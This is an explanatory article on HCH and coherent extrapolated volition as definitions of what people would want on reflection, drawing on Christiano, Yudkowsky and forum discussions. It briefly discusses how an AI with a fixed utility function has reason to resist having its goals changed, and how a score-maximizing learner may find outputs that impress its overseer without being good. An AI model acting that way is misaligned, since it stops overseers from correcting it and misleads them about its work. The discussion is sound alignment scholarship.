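# HCH and coherent extrapolated volition as definitions of what people would want on reflection

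## Why define an AI's goals by what people would want on reflection

HCH and coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) are two proposals for what should guide a very powerful artificial intelligence. Both come from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Each defines an improved version of human judgment and makes it the standard for the AI, rather than supplying a set of goals. In HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", a person answers questions and can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. CEV is what humanity would want if people were better informed and more like the people they wish to be, to the extent that those wants agree. Such a definition is an idealization target, meaning a description of the judgment an AI should follow, as distinct from any AI trained to follow it.

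In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) rejected two simpler plans. In one, designers write down what is good and have the AI pursue it. In the other, they have the AI do whatever people ask. He wrote the essay for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### What goes wrong with lists

His first argument against lists is that they leave out too much. Suppose that a person's values were a sum of components, U1(x) + U2(x) + U3(x) + ..., one for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. (He grants that human minds do not really run on utility functions, so the sum is only an illustration.) A designer who writes ten commandments gives the AI, at best, rough and partly wrong copies of the first ten components, and the AI will disregard U11 to U245 altogether. It might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty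 because liberty was not on the list. Commandments also rely on the listener already being human. An AI trained to make humans smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces, whereas a human student who hears that people should smile more fills in the rest from the emotional psychology that humans share.

A longer list could still leave things out. The philosopher William Frankena's catalogue of things good in themselves includes life, health, pleasure, happiness and more than 25 other things. Yudkowsky's later account of CEV, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* on the alignment reference site Arbital, cites that catalogue and calls it incomplete. Even a complete list could contain mistakes, and these would be hard to correct. An AI that maximizes a fixed utility function has reason to stop anyone from changing the function, since a changed function would lead to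 less of whatever the current one ranks highly.

In an example on Arbital, ancient Greeks with a superintelligence would have told it to optimize for glorious deaths in battle. Letting the machine's values drift would not have fixed this, because not every change is an improvement. Asking it what people would believe in a thousand years would not have helped either, because the machine would influence those beliefs, and people might by then have damaged their own minds while trying to modify them. The Greeks needed a test for moral progress that they could state without knowing where that progress would lead. Yudkowsky suggests counting changes of mind that come from learning facts, considering more arguments and understanding oneself better.

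This matters most for an AI that acts on its own and that nobody can correct. A short list of instructions is much less dangerous when operators can switch the system off and revise the list, and Yudkowsky himself thinks the first advanced AI should probably be built to perform limited tasks.

### Fred and the two boxes

Obedience has a different defect, because a person can ask for the wrong thing by mistake. Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the person helping him knows the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B. A volition is what a person would want given better information and reflection.

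Yudkowsky offers several descriptions of what is wrong with giving Fred box A. Fred will be disappointed, and he will predictably look back and wish he had chosen the other box. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and he would have chosen box B had he known the diamond was in it. The case feels easy because these descriptions all favor giving him box B, but they can conflict. For example, a drug that left Fred content with an empty box would take away the disappointment and the regret, but he still would not have what he wanted.

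Extrapolation means working out what a person would want if their knowledge, thinking or character changed in specified ways. People do this daily. For example, someone who goes to fetch a friend's orange juice and finds only lemonade will often bring the lemonade, guessing that the friend would want it if they knew there was no orange juice.

Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks him a much harder question: what should the code of a friendly AI look like? To answer, Fred would need years of education, answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps more intelligence. His possible future selves would probably write different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognize himself in any of those selves. But he already has some relevant wishes, such as not wanting a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even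 if he does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

The step from those wishes to a finished program is much less secure than the step to box B. Anyone can open the boxes, and Fred will then agree about where the diamond was. We can't check what an educated Fred would have wanted in the same way, and his approval after the education is good evidence only if the education was fair.

Yudkowsky thinks a person helping a friend should go no further than the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and have an evolved tendency to interfere in others' lives for their supposed good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. Yudkowsky does not extend this rule to a machine with the power of a genie. If the genie tries to explain why a wish is dangerous and Fred indignantly orders it to stop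 talking, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting the wish and shooting Fred. The exemption assumes that such machines would predict people far better than people do, and would lack the urge to meddle. Anyone who doubts either assumption has a reason to let Fred's refusal stand.

### Indirect normativity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the alternative is indirect normativity: giving an AI a procedure for finding the right goals instead of listing the goals. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the typical form, in which the AI's values are whatever a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the idea in one line, in an essay from his blog that survives as Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*:

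U(w) = the rating that a person would give to world w once they had reflected on it under ideal conditions.

Here U assigns a number to every possible world. Nobody can write U out, but the sentence still determines its values, much as "the number of grains of sand on this beach" determines a number that nobody has counted. An AI that pursued U would have to estimate it, and Christiano expects the AI to behave sensibly while uncertain about what the reflection would conclude.

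Yudkowsky favors extrapolating people's wishes mainly because the procedure can catch its designers' errors. If people would predictably come to regret a rule, that counts against the rule now. If they would not want their extrapolated wishes to govern anything, the system should replace itself with something else or shut down.

People who disagree about goals may also find it easier to agree on a procedure. Arbital gives the example of two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept an AI that assumed the other's figure, and neither would be happy with a compromise. But they could both agree on an AI that weighs evidence by the rules of probability. The comparison makes the moral case look somewhat stronger than it is. The electron has a mass whatever the physicists think, but Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that all humans embody the same implicit moral questions.

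The engineering proposal is easy to confuse with a moral theory that LessWrong calls *normative extrapolated volition*, which identifies what is right with the result of extrapolating a person's present way of deciding. The closest ideas in academic philosophy include the reflective equilibrium of John Rawls and Nelson Goodman, in which a person adjusts principles and particular judgments until they fit together, and the ideal advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, which appeal to the advice of a better-informed self. A designer can adopt an idealization target without believing any of this, and only has to think that the target would guide a machine better than a list would.

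### The two proposals

In CEV, the older proposal, the AI would extrapolate the volitions of all living humans and act where those volitions agree. Yudkowsky meant this as an initial dynamic, a first extrapolation procedure that may replace itself with one that people would prefer. He dated the proposal's contents to May 2004 and warned that he might scrap the idea in 2005. He kept it, and he and others edited LessWrong's page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* up to August 2023.

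*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 21 April 2012) gives what was, to Christiano's knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

HCH followed on 29 January 2016, and Christiano later reposted the definition as paulfchristiano (2018), *Humans Consulting HCH*. He called HCH the best way he knew to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment", but added that it had plenty of problems. Yudkowsky suggested the recursive acronym. HCH gives a real human, the base person, time to think and copies of themselves to consult, but it doesn't improve their character.

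### Four choices that every target makes

Designers who use a procedure to define an AI's goals still have to make moral decisions. They must decide whose judgment the AI should follow, what to change about those people before asking them, and how to combine their answers when they disagree. They must also decide whether to use the result to answer a question or to direct a system that acts on its own.

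| Choice | HCH | CEV |
|---|---|---|
| Whose judgment | One base person, whom the designers choose | All living humans |
| What changes about the person | Only their resources: thinking time and copies to consult | Their knowledge, thinking, character and shared history |
| How several people combine | No rule, since every copy is of the same person | The AI acts where extrapolated volitions strongly agree |
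| What comes out | An answer to a question | A direction for an autonomous system |

The rows are largely independent. The forum post *Alignment* proposes that an AI should do what its user would have wanted, and a commenter remarked that the author had reinvented CEV for a single person, without the "coherent" part. This proposal matches HCH in the first row and is close to CEV in the second. HCH's defenders could also run it separately for many base people, but they would then need a rule for combining the results, which the definition does not contain.

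If the definition starts from one person, much depends on who is chosen. Christiano based his hopes for HCH on a human who is "suitably prudent and wise". Yudkowsky did not want the designers to have that role, because he thought the programmers of the first superintelligence were ordinary people who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. He therefore included all living humans in the extrapolation base, the set of people whose volitions CEV extrapolates.

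The contrast in the last row is less sharp than it looks, because a method for answering questions can also direct an AI. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, an earlier essay on Arbital, Christiano notes that a machine that can find a person's considered judgment on anything can find the answer to "What should the machine do?" and then do it. *Indirect decision theory* similarly replaces U(w), which rates whole worlds, with U′(a), which rates an action a by how good Christiano would judge it to be after reflection. Actions are easier to judge than whole worlds, which are so large that a person might have to become someone very different to evaluate one. The reflection behind U′ also needs to be only as wise as the AI it guides, because consequences the AI cannot foresee cannot affect its choice. CEV requires much more of the reflection, since it in effect hands over the entire future.

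### The target and the trained system

Nobody can build HCH as defined, because it requires perfect imitations of a person and sets no limit on their number. Engineers could at most train a system to approximate it, and if that training failed, the failure would not be a flaw in the definition.

In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano imagines a machine with a powerful predictor that reads a log of questions, each followed by a person's answer, and predicts the next entry. When someone asks the machine a question, it replies with the predicted answer. It also draws a second question at random 1% of the time. The person spends a few days answering that question, consulting the machine as needed, and the question and answer go into the log. If the predictor is never wrong, the machine's answers exactly match the person's considered judgment.

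The questions are computer files of up to a gigabyte, and nearly all random files are gibberish, so a predictor could answer 99.999% of random questions correctly and still get every meaningful one wrong. The person's judgment doesn't cause this failure, and Christiano's fix doesn't change the definition. He has the predictor learn which questions actually come up and draws the training questions from those.

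The post by paulfchristiano reflects the same gap in its notation. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ, which is different from P's prediction of HCH. The human in HCHᴾ consults an imperfect machine rather than a perfect copy, so the machine's errors can affect the human's answers. HCHᴾ will generally be the worse prediction, but it is easier to implement.

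The same gap is wider in CEV. Yudkowsky joked that a programmer can call any process "volition-extrapolating", even one that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. The Greeks might choose CEV, decline on principle to look at its output, and still see their world turned into paperclips because the machine did something they had not foreseen.

Criticism of either proposal therefore has to specify whether it applies to the target or to the trained system. One objection to HCH as a target is that a bigot might remain a bigot after consulting a thousand copies of himself. If a predictor breaks down on unfamiliar questions, the problem is with the trained system, and a better target would not fix it. Yudkowsky compared arguing over targets to planning the victory party before the revolution, because without a technical solution the designer's intentions make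 no difference to the outcome. But he also thought that a project that solved every technical problem would fail at the last step if it had nothing good for the AI to do.

### Where the disagreement lies

People who agree that an AI's goals should be defined by what humans would want on reflection can still disagree about which definition to use, and much of that disagreement is about how to handle human flaws. HCH gives a person more time to think but leaves their prejudices and blind spots in place, in the hope that careful reflection will expose them. CEV would remove some of those flaws, so its designers must decide what counts as a flaw.

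There is also a dispute about whether people's views would converge on reflection. CEV gives direction only where extrapolated volitions agree, so it would give little guidance if better information left people as divided as they are now. HCH does not require agreement, but if people would not converge, the choice of base person settles questions that other people would have answered differently.

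The remaining dispute is over which target is safer to specify. HCH has a short and exact definition, but it can still pick out the wrong thing. CEV is defined more directly in terms of what people would endorse, but according to Arbital, even a phrase like "know more" seems complicated and value-laden. An engineer who gets such a phrase slightly wrong has specified a different target.

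## The case for HCH: the same person with more time and copies to consult

The definition of HCH uses only a person, a question and a machine that answers questions, so its designers don't have to interpret a phrase like "know more".

Call the base person H and the question Q. H works on Q and may ask the machine anything. The machine answers each question exactly as H would answer it if H had the same machine. So when H asks it a smaller question Q′, the reply is what a copy of H would say after working on Q′, and that copy may have asked further copies about parts of Q′. Write H(Q, M) for the answer that H gives to Q with a machine M to consult. HCH is then a machine for which

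HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH), for every question Q.

The definition of HCH refers to HCH itself. Mathematicians often use definitions of this kind, which work as long as the chain of references stops somewhere. The factorial of n, for example, is n times the factorial of n − 1, and the chain stops because the factorial of 1 is 1.

### How the recursion ends

Under the post by paulfchristiano, the commenter Richard_Kennaway asked how the chain of copies could ever stop. If H responds to a question by handing it to the machine, the copy does the same, and so does the copy's copy. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that this strategy creates an infinite chain in which nobody does any work. A better strategy is for H to answer simple questions directly and split harder ones into simpler questions.

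Suppose H wants to prove a conjecture and could do it given three lemmas, A, B and C. H asks copies to prove them. The copy working on A asks in turn for lemmas Aa, Ab and Ac, and the copy given Aa sends back a proof. H can attach to each question a record of the questions that led to it, so that a copy will notice if A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. The arrangement is wasteful because copies mostly communicate up and down the tree, and different branches may prove the same lemma thousands of times.

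A budget makes the recursion stop whatever strategy H follows. It limits the thinking time per copy, the number of questions each copy may ask and the number of levels. On the lowest level H works alone, and on every other level H consults the level below:

HCH₁(Q) = H(Q, no machine)

HCHₙ(Q) = H(Q, HCHₙ₋₁)

Once the designers have chosen H, the working conditions and the budget, these lines have exactly one solution.

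### Why there can be several solutions without a budget

Without a lowest level, the equation may have many solutions. Suppose H always responds to a yes-or-no question by asking the machine the same question and repeating its answer. If the machine answers yes with probability p, then H does too. The equation becomes p = p, which is true for every p, so H's behavior doesn't determine the answer. If H instead always gives the opposite of the machine's answer, the equation becomes p = 1 − p. The only solution is p = 1/2, so the machine answers yes or no with equal probability.

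Christiano had encountered this problem before he named HCH. In an earlier essay on Arbital, he writes J for the machine and R[J] for the answers a person gives after working for a few days with J to consult. He looks for a J with J = R[J] and calls this a reflective equilibrium, because further reflection does not change the machine's answers. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists if the machine can randomize its answers, but it does not guarantee that there is only one or that any of them is good.

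The essay also describes a bad solution, in which a text V, which Christiano calls a virus, leads whoever reads it to answer their own question with V. If the machine replies V to everything, then anyone who consults it will also reply V, and the equation holds. The commenter cousin_it raised the same possibility under the HCH post, as a "universal answer" that brainwashes each reader into repeating it. He added a milder case, in which HCH is irrationally convinced that God exists but has no proof it could share. He also asked whether an approximation to HCH would arrive at the right solution.

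Christiano conceded the main point, that H does not determine HCH uniquely if the chain of questions never ends. He also accepted that if one of the solutions is bad, someone has to rule it out, and he would not count on a method happening to find the good one.

Christiano's essay gives two reasons to think that a perfect virus is unlikely. People can answer some questions without consulting anything, so the machine could not reply to those with the virus, V, and it isn't clear that any text has this power over its readers. But he thought similar trouble was more plausible when people used the machine to search. Someone looking for the best plan to reach the moon could settle on a first guess, then ask the machine the same question, "What is the best plan?", and adopt the reply if it looks better than their guess. The version of the essay on Arbital explains that if the person has any chance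 of finding the best plan, this process will make it the fixed point. Christiano calls the approach dangerous. People using it select whatever looks best, so they would also select a text that looks best only because of its effect on them.

With a budget, V can no longer sustain itself, because the copies on the lowest level have no machine to read it from, so someone would have to write it first. A large search could still produce V by accident, if the copies looked through so many arguments that they found one that was persuasive and false.

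Christiano's defense is to have the person, H, check almost everything. Before reading an answer, for example, H can ask whether there is any reason that looking at it would lead to a mistake. H can make the same comparison in several ways, or split the work into smaller steps than seem necessary. Christiano compares this to computing with unreliable parts, where an error-correcting step helps only if it removes more errors than it introduces. That depends on how reliable H is to begin with, and every copy shares H's weaknesses.

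### What a billion one-day lives could achieve

It is hard to form any intuition about an unlimited tree of copies, so cousin_it proposed a specific budget. Each person may think for one day and ask ten questions, and there are ten levels. The number of copies is

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111.

At a day each, the copies do 1,111,111,111 person-days of work, or about 3.04 million person-years. But no copy lives longer than a day, and nine-tenths of the work happens on the lowest level, where a billion copies have nobody to ask.

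cousin_it wanted to know the hardest problem that this arrangement could solve. Christiano guessed that it was roughly enough to go from knowing no calculus to general relativity. He said that it depended on the person, that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it was one of them. A day isn't long enough even to become fluent in calculus, he pointed out, and he asked what a typical day would look like for people at different levels of the tree. The thread contains no reply.

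His doubt is reasonable, because the amount of labor probably isn't what limits such a tree. The copy at the top has a day to read ten answers and decide what they imply. If a physicist needs years to understand why general relativity is right, no ten answers will give a beginner that understanding in a day.

Christiano's guess depended on the copies being able to use pointers. A pointer is a label for a piece of data that lets a copy pass the data on without reading it. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research non-profit that studied how to break up hard questions, illustrates this with multiplication. H asks, "What is [300] * [5019]?", and the next copy sees only "What is #1 * #2?" It can ask someone else whether #1 equals 1, or open #2 and find the number 5019. Pointers could likewise let copies with very little time work on a whole book.

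Pointers would let the top copy direct work on a theory that no single copy has learned, because the knowledge would be in the messages. In an extreme version from Christiano's essay, each copy advances a long computation by one step and then asks for the result of the rest. No copy needs to understand the whole computation, because anyone can carry out a single step correctly. It is less obvious that discovering a physical theory breaks up into such steps. Much of the work is noticing which questions to ask, and a person may only notice them after months with the subject.

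Chess is a much easier case, and it shows that a person who plays badly could define a perfect player. To find out whether white wins from some position, H asks about the position that follows each of white's moves, and white wins if any of those positions is a win for white. H can recognize checkmate without help, so by induction HCH gives the correct answer for every position. This takes far more than ten levels, and H must keep track of repeated positions, because otherwise HCH could give any answer for a game that repeats forever.

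It is an open problem whether most important questions resemble chess in this respect. The factored cognition hypothesis is the claim that they do, meaning that people can split hard questions into pieces small enough for someone with little time to answer. Another commenter under the post, Rafael Harth, thought HCH's power depended on some version of this hypothesis, and found it unclear whether anyone with an hour per copy would give superintelligent answers.

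Kennaway objected instead that if H only asks the machine about smaller questions, the result is the answer H would have reached alone, only faster. This is roughly true of an H with perfect notes and unlimited time. It does little to weaken HCH as an idealization target, because the purpose is to find out what H would conclude with much more time than anyone has. The real H has only some decades, and an H who worked on one question for three million years might become a very different person.

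### Versions that engineers could train

HCH requires perfect copies and, as Harth noted, also requires time to stop for each person while the copies below them work. The versions that engineers could build replace the perfect copies with an algorithm's output.

In HCHᴾ, the algorithm is a predictor P. HCHᴾ differs from P's forecast of HCH mainly in the training data. Engineers can show a real person P's current answers, record what the person says and train P on the record. They can't do this for a forecast of HCH, because nobody has ever seen an answer from HCH to check the forecast against. Harth described HCHᴾ as the end of a series of training rounds. P first learns to predict the person alone, and each later round builds on the predictor from the round before. Strictly speaking, HCHᴾ is the limit of infinitely many rounds, so even this version can only be approached.

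A training method called iterated amplification follows this pattern. The person splits a question into parts, a system X answers the parts, the person combines the answers, and X learns to give the combined answer directly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) treats HCH as the fixed point of this process, where the training would settle if X imitated the combined answers perfectly. In practice the person soon becomes the bottleneck, so the experiments in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) trained a second model, H′, to imitate the person's part of the work and used it to produce X's training data. H′ has to learn only how to split questions and combine answers, which should take much less data than learning whole tasks. But it must keep learning throughout, because X's answers change as X improves. The finished system therefore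 differs from the definition in two ways, with X replacing the copies and H′ replacing the person who consults them.

The other main version, max-HCHᴬ, uses a reinforcement learner A, an algorithm that learns by trying things and receiving scores. The person scores each of A's outputs after consulting max-HCHᴬ, and A tries to maximize that score. In a second version of the definition, Christiano compared this with an A that maximizes the score HCH itself would give, which he thought much more likely to act well. But that A can't be trained conventionally, because nobody can supply HCH's scores as feedback.

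None of these systems can be more capable than the algorithm inside it. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCHᴬ could probably match its learner's capability but HCHᴾ probably could not match its predictor's. If he is right, engineers who want capability have a reason to choose max-HCHᴬ, even though a learner optimizing for high scores will also find outputs that impress the person without being good.

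Strong HCH extends the original definition, now called weak HCH, by letting copies message one another directly, pass on pointers to other copies and share an external memory. With these additions, the copies could together carry out any computation that a computer can. Knowledge can build up in the shared memory, which partly answers cousin_it's doubt about calculus. But the additions also weaken one attraction of the simple tree. A person can consult the same helper repeatedly, so the helper may accumulate a long history, and copies that follow instructions from the shared memory may be running a procedure that none of them has judged as a whole.

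### Why leave the person unchanged

The case for HCH over more ambitious targets is that it is modest. Christiano values it partly because he can state it exactly. To finish the definition, a designer only has to pick a person, a room with a computer, and a budget. The designer doesn't have to say what it means for someone to have grown up further, or how much a person may change before their opinions stop counting as theirs.

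The designers also do not need a theory of wisdom. *Safe AI from question-answering* makes this argument for a closely related plan, in which an AI does whatever its user would tell it to do after deliberating. Because the user could tell such an AI to change its own code in any way, the plan commits the user to almost no philosophical position, not even the assumption that there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. The same reasoning applies to HCH. If designers disagree about whether animals matter as much as people, they do not have to write an answer into the definition, since H can spend a very large number of person-days on the question.

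Any improvement in H's thinking comes from H. In Christiano's essay, the person asks the machine about methods as well as facts, including which experiments to explore, which considerations they may have overlooked, and what is wrong with the approach they were about to take. If H suspects that they are too hasty, they can have other copies look for signs of haste. If H decides that a more elaborate procedure would judge better, H can recommend it. Anything H does not regard as a flaw will stay. Defenders of HCH can accept this, because the alternative is for the designers to decide which of H's attachments are mistakes and remove them before H has a say.

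Changing people first also makes their approval less informative. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano described a similar fear about the future: a society that goes down a bad path will by construction be happy with where it ends up, and nobody outside it will be there to notice the mistake. He was talking about how AI may affect the way real people think, not about HCH, but the point applies to any target that transforms people and then asks them what they want. In weak HCH, every copy begins the day as H and has no time to become someone else. Conclusions can still drift, since a series of small arguments may lead to an answer far from anything H would have accepted at the start, even if each step seemed reasonable to the copy that took it.

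HCH also doesn't assume that H knows more facts. H can't learn the mass of Mars by thinking for a few days or consulting more copies, unless H already knows enough to work it out or can look it up. Christiano doubted that this was a drawback when the question is what a machine should do. If the answer depends on an unknown fact, H can tell the machine to run an experiment. Even if a definition gave H the results of every experiment, the machine would still have to run the experiment because it doesn't have those results.

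A four-year-old is the hardest case for this argument. Even with a few days per question and any number of copies, a small child's considered judgment about political economy would be no better than the first thing that came into their head. Adults with only a few seconds per question would not do much better. A wiser being might similarly think that HCH was a fine process but that the people in it were not smart enough to use it. Christiano replies that adults may have crossed a threshold, because unlike the child they know to ask how they should approach a question, and in a few days they have time to use the answer. Such a threshold is plausible in chess, where an adult with copies would probably play perfectly and the child would still play terribly. Ethics has no comparable test, because it has no equivalent of checkmate to recognize. Christiano adds that even without a threshold, a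 person's considered judgment is probably much wiser than the person is now.

Christiano conceded from the start that HCH had many problems. His requirement that the base person be prudent and wise also makes the proposal somewhat less modest, because the designers must be able to recognize a wise person, even if they may not need a theory of wisdom. A more cautious person also makes the system less capable, and Christiano did not know whether anyone could be cautious enough to be safe without making it too weak to be useful.

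*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* likewise makes the outcome depend on which humans take part and what policy they follow. It also gives a reason for hope: a tree made up entirely of people should contain no source of optimization except those people, and the designers can control what they do. That control would have to be good, because nothing in the definition corrects the person from outside. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), formal studies of debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge, treat human judgments as defining what is correct. The paper itself instead has a human check an AI's claims and allows for human error. HCH, like the studies of debate, treats human judgments as correct by definition, so if H misjudges a small question, the mistake is part of the target and a perfect imitation will reproduce it.

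Christiano has said that HCH is one way to make precise the vague idea of what a person would think after 10,000 years. In a later comment thread, he warned that this phrase carries a presumption of alignment, the assumption that the person would still want what we hope they want. He said this assumption does not automatically hold for HCH, or for a real person who lived for 10,000 years.

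## The case for CEV: better-informed and better people, taken together

In CEV, the AI models how people would be after certain changes and consults those modeled people. In a sentence he called poetic, Yudkowsky described CEV as what people would wish for if they "knew more" and "thought faster", if they were closer to the people they wish to be, and if they "had grown up farther together". He went on to say that the AI should follow the extrapolation where it converges, act where people's wishes cohere, and extrapolate and interpret those wishes as people would want it to.

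### What the AI does to its model of a person

Yudkowsky imagined that the AI would model each individual mind in as much detail as the task required. When a reader asked whether extrapolation meant looking for trends in what people have wanted through history, he answered by describing operations on the model. The AI would insert new knowledge, have the modeled person think for a year, and see what opinion they held after growing up for fifty years. It would have to estimate how these operations would turn out, which Yudkowsky considered a question of plain fact, but it would not have to carry them out in full.

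Inserting knowledge, as with Fred and the diamond, is the simplest operation, and HCH has no equivalent.

Extra thinking time is closer to what HCH provides. Suppose someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought would prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear. The AI should follow the simple method. But Yudkowsky also used "thought faster" to include thinking better, including with more neurons. HCH's copies never get more neurons, so the base person can still follow their reasoning.

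Under the clause about the people we wish we were, the extrapolation changes a person's character. Yudkowsky distinguishes "human", what people are, from "humane", what people wish they were. If someone hates an enemy but hopes to outgrow the hatred, the AI has a reason to give less weight to wishes that come from it. That person sets the standard, not the designers. Yudkowsky considered having the designers extrapolate compassion but not hatred. He objected that anyone who calls compassion the better trait is already using a human ability to judge, and he wanted the AI to extrapolate that ability.

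CEV also imagines people growing up together, because people form their views in company and Yudkowsky hoped that company would make them nicer. The AI would therefore extrapolate how people influence one another, rather than what each person would become alone, and would leave out influences that they would not want to count.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, favor extrapolating values but call the clause about growing up together "especially vulnerable". They make the remark only in passing, but one possible reason is that people who grow up together change one another's minds partly through charm, status and repetition, and the outcome may depend on who talks to whom first. The AI would need a standard for good influence to remove those effects, and if it kept them, it might end up extrapolating the values of whoever was most popular.

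These operations produce many possible futures for humanity, some of which depend on choices that people have not made yet. In those cases, the AI should leave the options open and wait for people to decide. Where people want different things, it should act only on wishes that add up instead of canceling, which depends on how many people hold them and how strongly.

People's wishes about the procedure count too. Before the AI works out what Fred's extrapolated self would want from it, it has to find out whether Fred wants a given desire to count.

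The AI would not need an accurate forecast of any one person. Yudkowsky thought the AI might be 99% confident that 78% to 82% of humanity would agree on some proposition, without knowing which individuals would, and that this might be enough to act on. He was more worried that a very detailed model of a person might itself be a person. Requiring the models not to be sentient would avoid this, but it might bias the results, for example about which simulations are sentient.

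### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how much the AI can rely on an extrapolation. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant.

Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. If someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and no computation by the AI can settle whether they will, their volition is spread over both possibilities. The wish to be a better person can reduce spread or increase it. Someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might, as a nicer person, predictably move to Australia. But if they don't know what kind of person they want to become, that uncertainty may affect millions of later decisions.

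Muddle is self-contradiction. A person is muddled about bananas if they would complain indignantly about not getting one but would not want it once they had it. Fred is muddled about the boxes if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person, and how shaky the steps leading to it are. The person's actual decision is at distance zero. A wish is at a short distance if they would readily agree once they heard the explanation, and at a medium distance if it would seem obvious in hindsight, but only after long education and argument. At a long distance, the person would not understand the wish at all, so they would not even find it outrageous.

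A volition can do well on two of these measures and badly on the third. An AI might predict with near certainty what someone would want after ten thousand years of growth, and find no contradiction in it, even though nobody alive could understand it. Better predictions would not reduce the distance between that wish and the present person. Custom can change that distance. Yudkowsky suspected that if people routinely edited their own minds, they would see regret after such an edit much as they see Fred's regret about the box.

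### Why distant selves can forbid more than they can command

Every improvement the AI makes to its model tends to add distance between the modelled people and present people, so the AI needs a rule for how much authority the improved people should have. Yudkowsky gives the example of people who, if they grew for long enough, would become powerful and alien beings with an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thinks this may not be a good reason to encourage present people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

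His general rule is that distance, spread and muddle should weaken a "do this" much faster than a "don't do that". One justification is that a prohibition usually rules out only a narrow range of futures, while steering humanity into a narrow range rules out nearly all the others, so the AI needs less agreement to prohibit something. A mistaken "do this" can also do far more harm. If cheesecake turns out to be worthless, humanity would have lost very little by protecting it, but almost everything else by devoting the world to it.

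The rule is less cautious than it looks when a prohibition blocks something that people badly need. If the distant selves objected to a new medicine for incomprehensible reasons, obeying them would let people die. Many prohibitions, each narrow enough to need little agreement, could also together leave very few futures to choose from, and the AI would then be directing humanity. To prevent this, it would have to judge prohibitions by their combined effect, and Yudkowsky gives no rule for doing so.

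He is firmer about what the AI should do when spread and muddle are too great for any conclusion. It must not guess. It should leave the problem open and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down, so that the attempt fails visibly and safely.

### A first procedure that can replace itself

The procedure described so far is only an initial dynamic. Programmers have to make it definite enough to run and good enough to answer very hard questions, but not perfect. Once it works, the AI can use it to work out how people would want their volitions extrapolated, and then, more broadly, what code humanity would want it to run. The answer might be a constitution, or a program that does no extrapolating.

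*What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), a list of Yudkowsky's positions from a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, makes this self-replacement the core of the proposal. The AI superposes the reflective equilibria that humanity might reach, finds the new code with the most coherent support among them, and overwrites itself with that code.

Yudkowsky separates the initial dynamic from what he calls a Nice Place to Live, a world that people might enjoy if CEV stayed in charge for a time. In such a world, for instance, CEV would set a few background rules that anyone could learn, and would not manage individual lives. (Aging and death are an existing background rule, which he would like to change.) But he would not build his ideas for this world into the initial dynamic, because they are guesses, they make the system more complicated, and it is harder to remove a rule from the structure than to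 add one later. A good initial dynamic should produce them anyway if people would want them.

Yudkowsky soon applied the same reasoning to his own rules about agreement and influence, which include the stronger veto. Such rules could make the programmers' first design too hard to change, since people would have to compromise even to end the requirement to compromise. He concluded that a strong enough agreement should perhaps be able to rewrite the whole procedure, and that the influence rules belonged in the initial dynamic only if they did not prevent this. He declared the essay obsolete within two days of writing it because he had confused the two purposes, and he corrected this in the published version without withdrawing CEV.

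The correction leaves a conflict that Yudkowsky did not resolve. The veto rule protects present people from commands they could not understand, but if a large majority of extrapolated people can rewrite everything, they can also remove that protection. To make the rule a dependable safeguard, a designer has to make it hard to rewrite, which turns it into one of the permanent rules he wanted to avoid.

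His dislike of irreversible steps is also why he starts with everyone's volition combined. He calls himself strongly individualistic, and he considered an AI that would give each person their own extrapolated wish. But separate individual volitions could not rewrite the rules for how they interact, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent. A collective procedure could still hand decisions over to individuals later.

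### Why change people before asking them

People reject some of their own desires. Muehlhauser and Helm illustrate this with second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires. Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't. Anthony, a sociopath, reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help others. Ryan no longer desires his wife after a brain injury, but wishes he did. An AI that served these three people's present desires would be serving desires they reject.

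People also misread their own motives. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment by Johansson and colleagues in which men looked at photographs of two women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give a man the photograph he had rejected, then asked him why he had chosen it. Very few men noticed the switch, and the rest readily gave reasons, such as liking the woman's smile when the woman they had chosen looked solemn.

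The experiment is weak evidence about convictions people have held for years, because a quick choice between two strangers matters little. But it does suggest that a sincere explanation can be made up. This is a problem for HCH, because its copies can only question one another and would all be inclined to make up the same story. An AI with a model of the person's mind could look for the real cause.

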